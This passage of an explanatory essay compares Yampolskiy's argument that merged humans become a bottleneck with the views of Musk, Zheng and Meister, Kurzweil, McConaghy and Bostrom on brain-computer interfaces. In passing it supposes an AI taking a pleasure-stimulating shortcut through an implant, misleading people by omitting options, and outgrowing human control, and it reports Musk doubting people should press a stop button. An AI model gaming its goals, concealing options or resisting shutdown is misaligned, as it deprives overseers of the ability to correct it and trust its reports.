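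## How his view compares with those of Elon Musk and transhumanist writers

Musk and Yampolskiy both expect AI to outpace unaided people. Musk thinks the weak point is the interface between brain and computer, which engineers can speed up, while Yampolskiy thinks it is the brain itself, which would be just as slow with a faster interface.

### Musk's case for a faster link

Musk thinks people have already started to merge with machines. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the mind has three layers. The limbic system, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, supplies drives such as hunger and lust. The cortex thinks and plans. Phones and computers form a digital "tertiary layer", so anyone who uses them is "already a cyborg".

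Musk said people communicate too slowly with the digital layer. He put the average person's output at less than one bit per second over a whole day, whereas an AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He said even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for a few words from a person, and would find it "like talking to a tree". He wants Neuralink to treat injuries first, and to consider augmentation more widely once thousands of people have used the implants for years with minimal risk.

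His figure for the average person is about right. An adult speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, which is just under one bit per second if each letter carries about one bit. But the average is low mainly because people are silent for most of the day, and a faster channel would not change that. Even at the megabit per second Musk hopes for, a person would be a million times slower than the AI he describes.

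When Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for people, Musk suggested that they could be a "source of will". He argued that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, yet spends much of its effort trying to satisfy it. An AI might do the same for the whole person, and a faster connection between the two would tie the AI more closely to what the person wants. Musk therefore disagrees with Yampolskiy's first premise that only ability counts as a contribution.

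Unlike an AI, the cortex cannot separate from the limbic system, because it evolved with that system, shares its blood supply and depends on it for motivation. An AI would depend on human drives only if its developers managed to build it that way, which is the control problem again. Musk's own example also suggests a risk. He noted that people mostly have sex for pleasure, not to have children, so the cortex satisfies the drive without fulfilling the purpose for which the drive evolved. An AI that set out to make limbic systems happy could take a similar shortcut by stimulating pleasure directly through the implant. Musk offered his idea only as something that might happen "in a benign scenario", which assumes that the AI would already be well disposed toward us.

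### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at Caltech, argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the brain cannot think much faster than the mouth or fingers can move. If it could, Musk would be right to blame the interface. They estimated how fast people can take in or produce information in a range of tasks by working out how many outcomes were possible in each task, converting that number into bits and dividing by the time taken.

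| Task | Information and time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 120 words a minute, about 1 bit per letter | 10 |
| Giving a spoken presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 5 |

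The last three rows come from record-level performances, and all five are within about a factor of two of 10 bits per second. The senses gather around a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles these signals, from an "inner" brain, which reduces them to the few bits needed to control behaviour. They do not know why the inner brain is so slow.

Zheng and Meister's first preprint has a section called "The Musk illusion". In any second a person could do any one of about a thousand things, and Zheng and Meister think this makes people feel they could do them all at once if only their mouths were faster. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, with or without electrodes. Meister told Scientific American that an implant would not let Musk communicate faster than a telephone does.

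Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is about at this limit. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a way to settle the argument. If users reach 100 bits per second of deliberate choices in the next few years, Zheng and Meister are wrong. If the record levels off while the number of electrodes keeps growing, the bottleneck Musk describes was never the main one.

All these measurements involve a body, so they may miss a faster stream of thought inside the head. Rubik's cube competitions provide some evidence against this, because competitors study the cube before they start turning it, and they take in information about as slowly as they later act on it. But Zheng and Meister accept that nobody can directly test whether the brain absorbs information faster than it can report it. In *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, Paradromics similarly objects that Zheng and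 Meister's conclusion assumes 10 bits per second captures everything. The objection could still be right even though Paradromics sells high-data-rate implants and has an interest in the answer.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, also allows for a faster inner stream but gives a reason to doubt that an implant could use much of it. A better implant records more neural activity, and software can decode more of it. But the brain prepares many words and actions that a person never chooses to say or do. The person has to select and confirm a decoded signal before it counts as something they meant, and that takes time however many electrodes there are. Jiang expects better implants to reduce errors and shorten delays, and thinks predictive software could save users some of the choosing, but doubts that meaningful communication will speed up by several orders of magnitude.

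The evidence so far therefore supports Yampolskiy's view of where the bottleneck is. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information as fast as a champion card memoriser for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. An AI communicating at a terabit per second could transmit that much in about a thirtieth of a second.

### Steering with a few bits

Musk could reply that a slow human is good enough, because giving directions takes far less information than carrying them out. At 10 bits per second, a person could in principle pick one option out of more than 10³⁰ in ten seconds. Jiang explains that two people who share a language, a history and a situation can say a lot in a few words, because the listener already knows most of what the speaker means.

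A thought experiment by Zheng and Meister also supports this. A paralysed person tells a robot to fetch a sip of beer, and the robot predicts the rest of what the person wants. If AI could learn people's goals this well, ten bits per second might be plenty.

Musk can use this reply to defend a role for human will, but it removes most of the reason for healthy people to have the operation. If steering takes only a few bits, most people can steer by talking. Zheng and Meister likewise conclude that the necessary bits can generally travel through interfaces that do not require holes in the skull.

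It also leaves the person dependent on whoever prepares the options. A person can choose one of a thousand plans in a second but would need far longer to understand them all, so the AI has to shorten the list and explain what is on it. The person then has real control only if the AI is honest about what it left out. Yampolskiy would say that nobody can guarantee such honesty from a superintelligence, and by 2026 Musk more or less agreed.

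### Musk's move from merging to building AI

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Ginevra Davis recalls in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Yampolskiy expects the human part of a hybrid to be similarly useful only at the beginning.

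Musk proposed merging with AI as a way to avoid that future. In a remark collected by organism.earth, he said that in the best case "we effectively merge with AI". According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also said on the television programme *Axios on HBO* that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

Musk was also helping to build AI. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, after Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of speciesism for taking humanity's side. He started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had sped up AI in a way he never intended. According to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he felt he could "be sad about it or join the club".

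Musk had also stopped expecting people to stay in charge. In February 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He put his hopes in the AI's values instead. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep people around because they are more interesting than rocks, and because getting rid of them would free up resources for only a tiny number of extra robots. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that people might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk granted that his arguments were about probabilities, and pointed out that humans have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are still endangered.

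In October 2026 Musk gave the old bootloader metaphor a more cheerful meaning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thought humanity could count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success. But he also said humans should remain as a last line of safety, in an interview that *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December and Huxiu (2026) published in an edited Chinese translation. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), he reasoned as an engineer that people have proved they can cope with conditions on Earth, while digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable.

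That gives humans something to contribute even if they are much less intelligent than AI, which Yampolskiy's bottleneck argument does not. But it is hard to reconcile with merging. A backup is useful because it keeps working when the main system fails. A brain that depends on the AI for much of its thinking might fail when the AI does, so people who stayed separate would make better backups.

Yampolskiy told Rogan that Musk had decided superintelligence was coming anyway and might as well be his. Musk's own account supports the first half of that claim. According to another of Huxiu's translations, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that no individual could stop the race, so the choice was to watch or to take part. He gave a different motive for taking part, that it might let him correct the technology's course, though he could have had both motives.

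Musk and Yampolskiy now agree that people cannot control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Yampolskiy wants governments to ban it, whereas Musk told *The Economist* that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and that he sometimes thinks people should not press a stop button if they had one.

### Kurzweil: the AI becomes part of you

Kurzweil, one of the best-known transhumanists, has predicted for decades that humans will merge with AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to reach human level by 2029. He thinks that during the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the neocortex, the outer layer involved in reasoning and language, to computers in the cloud. He expects this to make human intelligence millions of times greater by 2045.

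Kurzweil accepts much of what Yampolskiy says about the biology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that the machine part of a person's intelligence would keep growing exponentially while the biological part stayed about the same size, so the machine part would eventually predominate. But he counts both parts as the person. On his view, someone who does 99.9% of their thinking in the cloud is contributing all of it, so Yampolskiy's premise that the person ends up contributing almost nothing is false by definition.

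Whether Kurzweil can justify that definition depends partly on personal identity and partly on how the system works. Extra computing power that runs on a person's own memories and goals could reasonably count as part of that person, but a general AI that millions of people rent from the same company looks more like a very capable adviser with a fast connection. Kurzweil's dates are also a problem for anyone who wants merging as a safety measure, because he expects AI to reach human level before the brain connections arrive. For several years, people would have to manage a human-level AI, and probably its more capable successors, without enhanced brains.

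### McConaghy: get there first

Trent McConaghy, an engineer who co-founded the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol, treats the timing as the main problem. His proposal, *bci/acc*, is to accelerate BCIs so that people become superintelligent soon enough to compete with AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI may be only years away, and people cannot rely on stopping or controlling it.
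2. To hold their own, people will need to be superintelligent too.
3. BCIs are the most practical way to get there, and consumer products can pay for their development.
4. As the connection improves, people can add more and more computing power to their own minds.

This is the most direct challenge to Yampolskiy's third premise. He assumes that the AI improves while the person does not, but McConaghy wants the person to improve as well.

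Living tissue would be too slow to upgrade, but if the improved part is silicon, the enhanced person's brain becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the brain and its first digital module do equal amounts of thinking, and the module then becomes 1,000 times more capable. The brain would then do about 0.1% of the thinking, and if the module has to wait for it, a rival that runs the same module without a brain will be faster.

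McConaghy can answer, as Kurzweil does, that the module is part of the person. He could also argue that a module that grew gradually around someone's brain might take on their values, a possibility Yampolskiy acknowledged in 2015. That would be very valuable if it worked. But a module powerful enough to make its owner superintelligent would be close to a superintelligence itself, so its makers would need to know how to make it safe before anyone used it.

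The race also looks hard to win. Neuralink has implanted a few dozen people in almost three years, all in medical trials, and brain surgery cannot scale as quickly as software. Non-surgical headsets could spread much faster, but the skull blurs the signals they pick up, so they lose much of the detail that the plan requires.

### Bostrom: why bother with the brain?

Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, so he had no objection in principle to enhancing people. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), he doubted that BCIs would lead to superintelligence. He thought surgery carried serious risks, such as infection and bleeding, and that healthy people could get most of the same benefits by using a computer in the normal way. This puts him at odds with Yampolskiy's second premise, that linking a person to today's AI would make them superhuman in many ways.

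He also anticipated the problem that Zheng and Meister later measured. He pointed out that the eyes already deliver millions of bits per second, so sending the brain more data would not make anyone think faster unless the parts that make sense of it improved too. Those parts make up nearly the whole brain, so the implant would have to be a kind of artificial brain. Anyone who could build one would already have human-level AI and could run it on an ordinary computer without surgery.

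Bostrom considered the hope that a brain would gradually learn to exchange thoughts with a permanent implant. He doubted this because each brain represents ideas in its own way, with no standard format that a computer could read or another brain could use. AI may make translating these representations easier than it seemed in 2014, since decoders now learn individual users' patterns, but so far only for movements and words.

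Bostrom reaches a conclusion close to Yampolskiy's with a shorter argument. He doubts that anyone would need to build the hybrid.

| Who | What merging is for | What the human contributes | What happens to the human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | A temporary gain in ability | Almost nothing once AI is smarter | The system removes or bypasses it |
| Musk in 2024 | Keeping up with AI | Will and purpose | It stays, if the AI is benign |
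| Musk in 2026 | No longer his main hope for safety | Interest to the AI, and a backup if it fails | It survives without being in charge, if the AI has the right values |
| Kurzweil | Multiplying a person's own intelligence | Everything, since the AI is part of the person | It becomes a tiny share of the mind |
| McConaghy | Competing with superintelligent AI | An enhanced mind with its own goals | It probably shrinks to a small share as the silicon grows |
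| Bostrom | Little that a screen cannot already do | No more than a person at a keyboard | Nobody needs it once human-level AI exists |
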